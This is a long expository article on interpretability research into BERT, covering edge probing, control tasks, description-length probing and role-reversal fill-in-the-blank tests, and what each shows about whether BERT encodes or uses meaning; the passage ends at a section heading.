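# Adversarial tests of BERT and the gap between the meaning it encodes and the way it behaves

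## BERT, and the difference between encoding, use and robustness

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. Given a piece of text, it produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each word or part of a word. The researchers trained it on a large body of plain text and published the weights so that other people could adapt it to different tasks, such as sorting film reviews, finding names in news reports or picking the answer to a question out of a passage. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported that the model did better than any earlier system on eleven language tasks. Two years later, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model.

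Some of those studies are hard to reconcile with others. Given only BERT's vectors, a simple classifier can often identify whether a word names a person or a place, and who in a sentence acted on whom. Yet systems built on BERT may change their answers when somebody replaces one name with another, or make mistakes when somebody swaps the subject and object. Both findings can be true of the same model, partly because of how BERT works.

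### How BERT works

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed WordPiece vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word like "John" is a single token, while rare words are split into several, so an unusual surname may become three or four tokens. The model looks up a stored vector for each token, then adds a vector for its position and another that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text of the input (some tasks use a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage). At this point the vector for "pushed" contains no information about who pushed whom.

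That comes from the layers above, which follow the Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. The layer combines its heads' outputs, runs the result through another small network, and passes a new vector for each token to the next layer. After a few layers, the vector for "pushed" depends on the whole text, both before and after the word. GPT, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2018, let each token draw only on the tokens before it.

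Devlin and colleagues built BERT in two sizes. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters, which are the numbers the model adjusts during training. The large version has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and 340 million parameters.

Pretraining consisted mostly of guessing missing words in about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. A program chose 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text at random, and BERT had to predict the original tokens. The program replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. It used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in the texts people later feed to the model, so training only on masked positions would create a mismatch between pretraining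 and later use. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source or came from somewhere else, and was right 97% to 98% of the time. Nobody labelled people, places or who did the pushing in a sentence, so whatever BERT's vectors contain about such things got there because it helped with these two tasks.

Developers adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adding a small output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. To sort texts into K classes, the base model needs a new layer with K × 768 weights. The layer multiplies the final vector of a special token at the start of the input by these weights and converts the results into probabilities. With two classes, this adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million. To find names, the layer uses the final vector of each word's first piece to tag the word as a person, a place and so on. For question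 answering, it scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the old weights as well as the new ones, so a BERT that sorts reviews and a BERT that finds names are different models with the same starting point.

Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT without changing its pretrained weights. On CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text with the names marked, they trained a separate network on the frozen vectors from BERT's top four layers. It reached an F1 of 96.1 on the development data, against 96.4 for fine-tuning the whole base model. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the names found that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct names that are found, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) So pretraining had already put nearly everything the task needed into the vectors. But the same kind of network scored 91.0 with only the stored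 vectors from the bottom of BERT, before any attention is applied. A good part of recognising names therefore depends on having seen the words before, plus what a separately trained network can extract from the sentence.

Encoders like BERT are still in use, though much larger models that generate text have taken most of the attention. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list their current uses as fetching documents for a text generator to draw on, filtering pretraining data for new models, and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, still recommends them where the input is bounded and the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. The experiments in *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compared matched pairs of encoders and generators, also favoured masked-word training for classification and retrieval.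 However, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, and found that text encoders fell from 76.8% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 32.8% in 2025. The original BERT weights still draw traffic, and Hugging Face's *BERT community* page shows a count of 41.8 million beside one base model. But Longpre and colleagues warn that automated software accounts for much of the downloading of models from before 2023, without anyone making real use of them. Newer encoders also differ a good deal from BERT. Park and colleagues trained UltraBERT on two trillion tokens, with two masking rates at once, so results from the 2018 weights need to be measured again before anyone applies them to newer encoders, let alone to text generators.

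### Five properties of one sentence

Researchers have looked for several kinds of meaning in BERT's vectors, and one sentence can illustrate them all: "Mary pushed John, and the push caused his fall."

Mary and John both have the entity type "person"; other types include organisation and place. "John" and "his" refer to the same man, and grouping such expressions together is called coreference resolution. Mary and John also have semantic roles, which are the parts they play in the event. Mary is the person pushing and John is the person pushed. A relation is a labelled link between two mentions in a text, such as the cause-and-effect link between "push" and "fall" here.

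Proto-role properties break a semantic role into finer attributes, such as whether a participant was aware of the event, acted on purpose, or was changed by it. If Mary pushes John by stumbling into him, she has the same role as in a deliberate push, but she lacks the attribute of acting on purpose.

Some of these properties are easier to guess from individual words than others. "Mary" nearly always names a person, so a classifier with a list of first names would do well on entity types without using the rest of the sentence. The same approach would not work for semantic roles, because "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary" contain the same three words, and only their order shows who pushed whom. A high score for reading roles out of BERT's vectors is therefore better evidence that the layers have combined the words than an equally high score for entity types.

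### Encoded, used, robust

BERT's vectors encode a property if a classifier, called a probe, can predict it from them better than a stated baseline. An experimenter freezes the model, runs labelled sentences through it, trains a small probe on some of the resulting vectors and scores it on the rest. A common choice is the lexical baseline, which is a probe's score on context-free word vectors alone. Without a baseline the score means little, as the 91.0 from BERT's bottom vectors suggests. Rogers and colleagues ask how far a result still concerns the original model if a more complex probe recovers more from it, since a large enough probe may be learning to compute the answer itself.

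A probe cannot show whether a system uses the information it encodes, because use is a matter of cause and effect inside the model. To test for use, the experimenter has to remove or alter the information in the vectors, leave as much else as possible untouched, let the computation continue, and see whether the output changes. Rogers and colleagues give the example of amnesic probing, which removes one chosen kind of information from the vectors. When its inventors removed the part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), BERT's word predictions got worse, so those predictions had depended on it.

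Robustness concerns behaviour, so it can be tested without examining the model's internals. A system is robust if its answers stay correct under a stated set of changes to the input. Some changes should not affect the correct answer. If John is renamed throughout, for example, the push still caused the fall. Other changes alter the correct answer in a known way, as when Mary and John trade places and the question is who pushed. A claim of robustness has to specify the changes it covers, because a system can handle every name replacement correctly and still fail whenever subject and object are exchanged.

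BERT's vectors can encode information that the system doesn't use. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to answer the question "Whom did somebody push?", and in every training passage the person who pushes is named first and the person who is pushed is named last. Choosing the last name always gives the right answer in training. Fine-tuning rewards right answers however the system reaches them, so the system may well learn this shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being what the task is about. If it does, it will answer "Mary" when given "It was John whom Mary pushed". A probe on the same vectors might still recover the roles almost perfectly, since pretraining could have encoded them.

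It is not always a fault when BERT doesn't use a property it encodes. A BERT that sorts sentences by topic should give the same answer regardless of who pushed whom, and not using the roles makes it more robust when they are swapped. Robust behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the property.

It is perhaps less obvious that a system can use information without being robust. A coreference system might decide whom "his" refers to partly by entity type, looking for a person. If an experimenter removes the entity types from its vectors and it begins to fail, it was using them. If the experimenter instead leaves the vectors intact and changes John to Jordan, which is also a country, the vector for "Jordan" may lean towards the category of place, and the system may fail to choose him. It uses entity type in both cases, but that information is less reliable for Jordan than for John.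 A system can also fail when the information is sound but a second cue outweighs it. For example, it may take account of who pushed whom and still give more weight to which name comes first.

### The inference from name replacement

In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers and colleagues discuss both what BERT encodes about meaning and how it behaves. They cite probing work by Tenney and colleagues, whose classifiers could detect entity types, relations, semantic roles and proto-roles in BERT's vectors. But they also call BERT "surprisingly brittle" when names are replaced, citing an experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues in which, they report, the replacements changed 85% of predictions in a coreference task. From this they infer that BERT does not form a generic idea of named entities, despite high probing scores for entity recognition.

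The idea behind it is reasonable. A reader who understands that John is a person, and that nothing else about him matters to the sentence, will give the same answer if the name is changed to Peter. If a system's answers change with the name, it may be relying on associations with particular names, and a probe could score well by picking up those same associations. The probe could learn name by name that "Mary" goes with person and "London" with place, even if nothing in the vectors corresponds to being a person in general.

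But unstable behaviour does not prove that the representation is missing. BERT's vectors might mark persons in much the same way whatever their names, while the coreference system relies on other information that varies from name to name. Pretrained BERT has no output for coreference, so researchers have to add one and train it on labelled examples, and that step could have introduced the instability. A changed prediction is also not always wrong, so the 85% does not by itself give the number of errors.

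Rogers and colleagues favour a different explanation in a parallel case involving syntax. Probing studies had found a good deal of syntactic information in BERT's vectors, yet the model's word predictions did not change when experimenters shuffled the word order or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues consider two explanations: either BERT's syntactic knowledge is incomplete, or BERT does not need it for its tasks. They think the second more likely, because extra training on parsing sentences had made little difference to performance on other tasks. For names, however, they conclude from a similar conflict between probing results and behaviour that BERT lacks the idea. They may be right in both cases, but they offer no test that would rule out the possibility that BERT also has the information about names and does not use it.

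Their discussion of limitations does quote the relevant caution from Tenney and colleagues: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." The same passage warns that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove the pattern is absent. Both warnings apply to names. Training a probe on one set of names and testing it on names outside that set would help show whether the vectors mark persons in general or only familiar ones. Removing that marking within a working coreference system would show whether the system had relied on it.

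## Probing studies: what can be read out of BERT's vectors

Rogers and colleagues contrast BERT's high probing scores with its trouble handling replaced names. Those scores came from edge probing, a method that Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) devised in *What do you learn from context?* and tested on BERT and three other models. They explain semantic roles with the sentence "Mary pushed John", which can also illustrate the probe.

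### How edge probing works

Suppose the task is to identify John's role in the pushing. The experimenters run the sentence through BERT with its weights frozen and collect the vectors from every layer. For each token, they take a weighted average of the layers' vectors, with weights learned separately for each task. They then give the probe only the vectors of two spans (runs of neighbouring tokens), here "pushed" and "John", so it has no direct access to "Mary" or to the order of the names. If it correctly identifies John as the one being pushed, either the two words alone were enough to predict the answer or BERT's layers added information about the rest of the sentence to their vectors.

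The probe is a small network that first reduces each vector to 256 numbers, using different weights for the first and second span. Within each span it scores the tokens, turns the scores into proportions and adds up the vectors in those proportions, so that a span of any length becomes a single vector. It then joins the two span vectors end to end, or uses just one for entity types, and passes the result through a two-layer network that gives every possible label its own probability. The probe can therefore assign several labels at once, as proto-roles require, since Mary may be both aware of the push and unchanged by it. Tenney and colleagues treated every label as a yes-or-no decision and computed F1 over all the decisions together.

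Human annotators supplied the spans that the probes classify. The entity probe receives "Disney" already marked as a name and only has to label it an organisation, whereas a working name-finder must also find the name and decide where it ends. Similarly, the coreference probe receives two expressions and predicts whether they refer to the same thing, while a coreference system has to find all such expressions in a text and sort them into groups. Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that do the whole job. A coreference system built on the same vectors could therefore be unreliable even if the probe scores highly.

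### Scores and baselines

For each task, Tenney and colleagues also measured a lexical baseline by training the same kind of probe on BERT's stored word-piece vectors. The table gives their F1 scores for the large version of BERT. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the full model reduced the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 100, as a share of that gap.

| What the probe predicts | Lexical baseline | BERT-large | Share of the distance removed |
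|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Coreference, difficult pronouns | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
| Proto-role properties, first collection (SPR1) | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-role properties, second collection (SPR2) | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |

Entity types have the highest score in the table, 96.5, but much of it comes from the names themselves. A probe that sees only the stored vectors for names such as "Disney" or "Mary", with no sentence around them, already reaches 91.8. The context that BERT's layers add raises the score by 4.7 points, a small gain but more than half of the 8.2 points left to gain. Because a probe can get so close to 96.5 from the names alone, that score should be cited with caution as evidence that BERT has a general idea of a person.

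A high baseline also does not prove that the probe has learned each name separately. The stored vectors for "Mary" and "Peter" may be similar because the two names appear in similar sentences, in which case a probe that has learned to label "Mary" would also label "Peter" correctly. Tenney and colleagues report a single entity score for their whole test set, which does not show whether the probe learned names individually or relied on similarities between their vectors.

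The baseline of 76.5 for semantic roles is more surprising, since the lexical probe has no information about whether John comes before or after the verb. In ordinary text, though, the words alone are usually enough to tell who did what. For example, "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" are enough to tell that the ice cream is what gets eaten. Sentences like the one about Mary and John are a minority in such a test, so even a score of 92.3 leaves some doubt about how well the probe does on them.

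The overall score for roles also combines core and non-core roles. Core roles, such as the one who pushes and the one who is pushed, are closely tied to grammar, and BERT-large raised the score for them from 76.3 to 94.6. For non-core roles, such as the purpose or cause of an event, the score rose only from 76.9 to 86.9. The proto-role scores, which concern the same verbs and participants in finer detail, barely changed. How well BERT encodes "roles" depends a good deal on which set of labels the experimenter picks. Some of the weakness on proto-roles could also come from the probe rather than from BERT, because the probe had only 4,900 training labels for the second proto-role collection, compared with 599,000 for semantic roles.

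Relations show the largest gain in points, 26.2, and Tenney and colleagues found a simple partial explanation. They also gave the lexical probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence. For relations, this bag of words recovered more than 70% of the gain that ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks, had achieved over its own baseline. A sentence that contains "caused" probably describes a cause and an effect, and the probe can learn this without working out how the two marked expressions connect. For entity types, the bag of words recovered 20% to 50% of the gain, depending on the model, and for the other tasks much less.

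Tenney and colleagues ran two further experiments, on ELMo alone, to find out where the rest of the gain came from. In the first, they also gave the lexical probe the words immediately beside each token. Averaged over the tasks, one word on either side closed 72% of the gap to full ELMo, and two words on either side closed 79%. Coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles depended more on distant words. In the second, they replaced everything ELMo had learned above its bottom layer with random weights. This model still beat the lexical baseline, though the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full improvement. Some of what a probe finds in context-dependent vectors is therefore there because the network mixes neighbouring words together, whether or not it has learned anything. The proportions may be different for BERT.

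BERT's weakest result by far is on difficult pronouns. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", grammar allows "they" to be either the characters or the audiences, so the reader has to consider which of them would want people to be happy. BERT-large scored 61.4 on pairs like this, with a margin of error of about six points, and its runs fell into two clusters, one in the mid-50s and one in the high 60s. The same probing method gives 91.4 for coreference in ordinary text, but not much better than guessing when the usual cues are missing. The probe had only 1,800 training examples of these difficult pronouns, compared with 248,000 of the ordinary kind, so the low score may not mean that BERT's vectors lack the information.

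### Where in the network the information sits

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) examined which of BERT-large's 24 layers matter for which task. The pipeline in the title is an older way of building language software, in which one program tagged the parts of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones found names, roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues found that BERT's layers follow roughly the same order.

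They measured this in two ways. Since the probe learns a weight for each layer, they could see which layers it drew on most. They also trained a series of probes, the first on the bottom vectors alone and each later one with access to one more layer, and recorded the gain in F1 that each layer ℓ brought, written Δ(ℓ). From the gains they calculated an average depth for each task:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

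The sums start at layer 1, so anything that can already be read from the bottom vectors does not count. A low value means that most of the improvement came in the early layers. Parts of speech came first, then phrases, then grammatical links between words, then semantic roles and coreference. Relations and proto-roles fit this order less neatly because their gains were spread over nearly all the layers. For entity types, layer 1 was enough for many examples, but a long tail of harder ones needed higher layers.

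Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences. One began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat". With only the lower layers, the probes labelled "toronto" as a place. Once they had enough layers to identify Toronto as the thing being smoked, the preferred label changed to organisation, correctly, since Toronto here is a team. This is better evidence than the overall entity score that the entity type is worked out from context, because the name alone suggests a place. But it is one example, from a set of sentences the researchers chose for their ambiguity.

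Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements behind this ordering but disputed the explanation. They pointed out that the tasks differ in context length, the distance between the first and last tokens of the spans. A name may take up two or three tokens, while the two expressions in a coreference example can be far apart. Examples with longer distances tended to need higher layers, so a task might appear late in the network merely because its test examples had long context lengths.

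Slobodkin and colleagues found that entity types had a higher expected layer than grammatical links within every range of context lengths. But the order reversed if all the entity examples had contexts of 3 to 5 tokens and all the grammatical links had contexts of 9 or more. By varying the mix of lengths for seven tasks on BERT-base, they could obtain 196 different rankings of the tasks. To show that BERT processes one kind of meaning before another, researchers therefore have to compare examples with similar context lengths.

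Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reexamined the statistics and called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". The expected layers correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933), but the averages of the learned layer weights did not (r = 0.319, which could easily be chance). They also objected to the expected layer itself, because averaging layer numbers assumes, without support, that the step from layer 2 to layer 3 is the same size as the step from 20 to 21. When they looked at the gains directly, every task had its largest gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer. On their reading, the data are equally consistent with grammar and meaning running side by side through the whole network, with meaning more spread out.

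Li and Subramani (2025), in *Echoes of BERT*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on eight linguistic tasks and concluded that the hierarchical organisation persists in newer models. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to BERT. It doesn't answer the objection about context length, since Slobodkin and colleagues also found the pattern in BERT and disagreed only about its cause.

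The spread of information across layers matters in practice because a fine-tuned system normally computes its answer from the top layer. Tenney and colleagues' probes scored 77.6 on relations and 88.2 on roles when given only the top layer and the bottom word-piece vectors, compared with 82.4 and 92.3 when given a mixture of all the layers. Some of what a probe can find in BERT is therefore harder to extract from the top layer, at least until fine-tuning changes the vectors.

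Neither way of locating information shows what BERT does with it. A probe may find the roles easily at layer 12 even if nothing in layer 13 uses them. Tenney and colleagues gave this caution, which Rogers and colleagues quote, and wanted studies like theirs to be read together with tests of behaviour.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the probe

Adding a layer sometimes lowered a probe's score, even though the probe could still use all the earlier layers. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the probe learned accidental features of its training examples. Niu and colleagues concluded from this that a probing score reflects both what the vectors contain and how well the probe learns, and that the two are hard to separate.

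Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 fixed tags, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this control task, because the probe has to recognise each word and remember its arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

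On ELMo's vectors, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted 97.3% of the real tags correctly and 92.8% of the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of only 4.5 points. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, did almost as well on the real tags (97.2%) but far worse on the random ones (71.2%), for a selectivity of 26.0. Much of the first probe's high score could therefore have come from memorization. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

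Selectivity could even change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on real tags, but the second was 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scored higher on the real tags because each word's identity was easier to recover from it.

The edge probes used on BERT also have hidden layers, and Tenney and colleagues published no selectivity scores for them. A control task for entity types might label "Mary" a place and "London" a person, then measure how many such labels the probe could learn. If it learned most of them, the high entity score would be weak evidence of a general category. The risk is smaller for roles, because the lexical baseline used the same kind of probe, with the same opportunity to memorise words, and reached only 76.5. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the 15.8 points that BERT added, though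 the probe may have combined some clues that BERT had left separate.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracts linguistic labels by prompting the model, reports an accuracy of 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. That result would make its method the least selective of those compared, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels can only come from the probe. The objection has some merit, because the control task requires the identity of each word, which the model's vectors supply.

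Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of the effort needed to predict labels from vectors. They imagine that Alice has a set of vectors with their correct labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

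One way to include it, the online code, is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any help from a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to compress the second, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on to the end. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to the last, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their vectors)

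where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the vectors, the probe picks it up from a few examples and the later blocks cost little. The alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far training moved it. The second term is the expected length of the message needed to send the labels yᵢ given the vectors xᵢ, averaged over weights drawn from β. A probe that has to memorise a long list of exceptions needs precisely set weights, and sending those takes a longer message.

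Code length and accuracy differ most clearly at ELMo's bottom layer. The probe was right on 93.7% of real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% of random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. At the next layer, the accuracies differed modestly, at 97.5% and 91.9%, while the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. The online code gave similar results, and Voita and Titov found code lengths more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size. These figures are for parts of speech in ELMo and can't be assumed to hold for roles in BERT.

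Both methods are still current. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, presents control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a description-length probe.

A more radical objection comes from Pimentel and colleagues, whose 2020 argument Niu and colleagues summarise: BERT cannot introduce any new linguistic information by processing a sentence. With its weights frozen, BERT is a fixed function, and the same sentence always produces the same vectors. Write I(A; B) for mutual information, the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Then

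I(role; BERT's vectors) ≤ I(role; sentence)

BERT's vectors cannot carry information about John's role that the sentence lacks. Everything BERT learned in pretraining went into the function that turns the sentence into vectors, and that function can only rearrange or lose what is in its input. In this strict sense, asking whether the vectors contain the roles is not very interesting, because the plain text contains them too. Hewitt and Liang make the related point that a powerful enough probe, with enough examples, can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input.

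Probing can still support a smaller but useful claim, that BERT can make information about roles much easier to extract, even though it can't add any. Voita and Titov accept that mutual information limits compression, but add that good vectors also let a simple model make the predictions. Ease of extraction matters in practice because the output layer that a developer adds for a classification task is very simple. Such a layer can make little use of a property that only a large probe can recover, unless fine-tuning makes that property more accessible.

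### Who did what to whom

These doubts all apply to semantic roles. The edge-probing score for roles came from ordinary text, where the words themselves often reveal who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote sentences without such clues. They tested BERT-base, GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), all without further training on the task.

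Their first experiment used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Each had a passive version with the same meaning, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and a swapped version with the opposite meaning, "The author saved the lawyer". The researchers represented each sentence by one vector (in BERT, that of the special token at the start) and measured which version was closer to the original. In all four models, the swapped version was closer, but people who rated the same pairs judged the passive version more similar. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens, or using the verb's vector in BERT, did not materially change the result.

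That result concerns what dominates the vector, and a small part of it could still encode roles. The second experiment tested for this with 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". A linear classifier received the difference between two sentence vectors and predicted whether the giver and receiver were the same in both sentences. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, so a trick that worked for one construction was unlikely to be enough. Most results, including BERT's, were below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best result, from one layer of GPT-2, was only slightly higher and varied widely between constructions.

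This result may not conflict with the 92.3, because the two studies tested different vectors on different tasks. Tenney and colleagues read the role of one participant from the vectors of that participant and the verb, using a probe with hidden layers. Denning and colleagues mostly used a single vector for the sentence, and left open whether other tokens hold the information. Deciding whether two sentences match is also difficult for a linear classifier. Suppose some number in the vector is high when the man gives and low when the woman does. Matching sentences then differ by zero, and mismatched ones by a positive or negative amount depending on which comes first, so no single cut-off separates the two groups. The low scores are good evidence that BERT's sentence vector does not represent the roles prominently or in a form that carries over easily from one construction to another, but they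 are weaker evidence about the vectors of the man and the woman.

The roles did show up in BERT's attention weights. Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the weights of each of the model's 144 heads, and the best head, in layer 11, reached 79% on unseen constructions. For comparison, 70.3% of the human participants rated matching pairs as more similar than mismatched ones when the sentences differed in one or two grammatical features. In most constructions, the attention weight from the verb to the giver was higher than from the verb to the receiver, wherever they appeared in the sentence. The researchers could run this analysis only on BERT, because in the other three models a word cannot attend to later ones.

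Unlike an added probe, this head is part of BERT's own computation. Its contribution may still be too small to matter, or later layers may not use it. Denning and colleagues did not test whether the head affects the words BERT predicts, and they leave that question to future work.

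## Word-prediction tests: what pretrained BERT does with roles and relations

A fill-in-the-blank test starts from the words BERT predicts, an approach Denning and colleagues left for later work. The experimenter replaces one word in a sentence with the mask symbol and reads off the probability that BERT gives each entry in its vocabulary at that position. BERT did the same thing throughout pretraining, so the test needs no further training and no added classifier, which could learn the task by itself. However, the test only detects information that changes the choice of a word. To find out whether BERT separates the one who acts from the one acted on, the experimenter needs a sentence in which the roles decide what goes in the blank.

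Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, took such sentences from psychology experiments. Psychologists measure readers' expectations with cloze probability and the N400. Cloze probability is the share of people who fill a blank with a given word when they have no time limit. The N400 is an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it varies with how well the word fits. Ettinger chose experiments in which the two measures had disagreed because the N400 had not reflected information that people used when they had time.

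BERT's scores depend a good deal on the format of the blank, so a low score can come from the wording of the test. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank so that BERT would predict a single word rather than the start of a phrase. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also tried leaving the full stop out. On Ettinger's commonsense test, BERT's accuracy was 52.9% with the full stop and 3% without it, and the role and negation tests showed a similar trend.

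### Reversing the participants

Ettinger's role test, ROLE-88, has 88 sentences in 44 pairs, which she took from an experiment by Chow and colleagues. In one pair, a restaurant owner forgot "which customer the waitress had ___" in the first sentence and "which waitress the customer had ___" in the second.

Both sentences use the same words, but "served" fits well in the first, where the waitress does something to the customer, and is odd in the second, where the roles are reversed. To favour the right verb, BERT has to get the roles from the word order and combine them with knowledge of what waitresses and customers usually do.

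Ettinger scored this in two ways. She checked whether the verb that most people chose was among BERT's top predictions, and she compared the probability of the same verb in the two orders. BERT passes the second test on this pair if

P(served | which customer the waitress had ___) > P(served | which waitress the customer had ___)

A model that took no account of word order would give both sides the same probability.

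| ROLE-88 | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Expected verb ranked first | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Expected verb in the top five | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Verb more probable in the fitting order | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| More probable by over .01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |

The third row is the best evidence that BERT's predictions depend on who did what to whom. Both versions of BERT moved the verb's probability in the right direction in most cases, but often by a tiny amount. Among people, the average difference in cloze probability between the two orders was .233, and Ettinger concluded that BERT was far less sensitive to the reversal than people were.

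That comparison slightly understates BERT's sensitivity to roles, because BERT spreads its probability over about 30,000 entries. A verb that drops from .008 to .0005 becomes sixteen times less likely, but the change is still below the .01 threshold. Ettinger warns that cloze probabilities and model probabilities are not directly comparable. The last row shows that the effect is usually small in absolute terms, but it doesn't establish that BERT ignores the roles in most sentences.

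The low accuracy in the first two rows is harder to interpret, because people often disagree about these sentences too. BERT-large's top five predictions included the most popular verb 28.0% of the time when that verb made up at most 17% of people's answers. Even when people agreed most, with over a third choosing the same verb, the top five included that verb only 52.9% of the time.

The two ways of scoring can give opposite results for the same pair of sentences. BERT-large ranked "served" first after both "which customer the waitress had" and "which waitress the customer had", so judged by its top word, it missed the reversal. But the probability of "served" was about .6 lower in the second sentence, more than twice the average human difference, and .37 lower for BERT-base. "Served" still ranked first because no other verb became more likely. Ettinger interprets her results to mean that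 BERT can tell the two orders apart but is weak at knowing what kind of event follows from the roles.

BERT-base and BERT-large differed on a second pair of sentences. After "the camper reported which girl the bear had", both predicted verbs such as "killed" and "attacked". When the girl and the bear changed places, making the girl the one acting, BERT-base still had "killed" and "bitten" among its top five predictions. BERT-large dropped them and predicted "taken", "left", "entered", "found" and "chosen".

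### Whether typical nouns explain the result

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci (2020), in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, object that a model could pass this test without working out any roles. Since waitresses typically serve customers rather than the reverse, BERT could favour the right order just by learning that "waitress had served" is a more likely sequence of words than "customer had served". They argue that a proper test would include uncommon cases, such as customers serving waiters.

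In a related check, Ettinger had replaced one noun at a time with a neutral word, giving "which one the waitress had" or "which customer the other had", and measured how often the expected verb stayed in the top five predictions. If the prediction depends on a single noun, replacing the other should make no difference. This was nearly true of BERT-base, whose score fell from 27.3% to 26.1% without the first noun and to 22.7% without the second. BERT-large fell from 37.5% to 18.2% and 21.6%, so it was using both nouns.

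This only partly answers the objection. "Customer" could help by suggesting a restaurant, which it does in either position, while "waitress had" supplies the rest of the cue. Ettinger also ran the check only on accuracy, not on the comparison between the two word orders, which provides the evidence for roles.

A fill-in-the-blank test probably can't avoid the problem entirely. People agree on a missing verb only when the nouns suggest one, so a usable sentence nearly always involves participants in typical roles. With neutral nouns, as in "The lawyer saved the author", nobody could guess "saved" from the other words. Testing neutral or untypical participants requires another kind of output, such as answers to questions about a passage. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci fine-tuned BERT to answer such questions, and it scored lower when the question and the passage gave the participants in different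 orders.

### Small test sets

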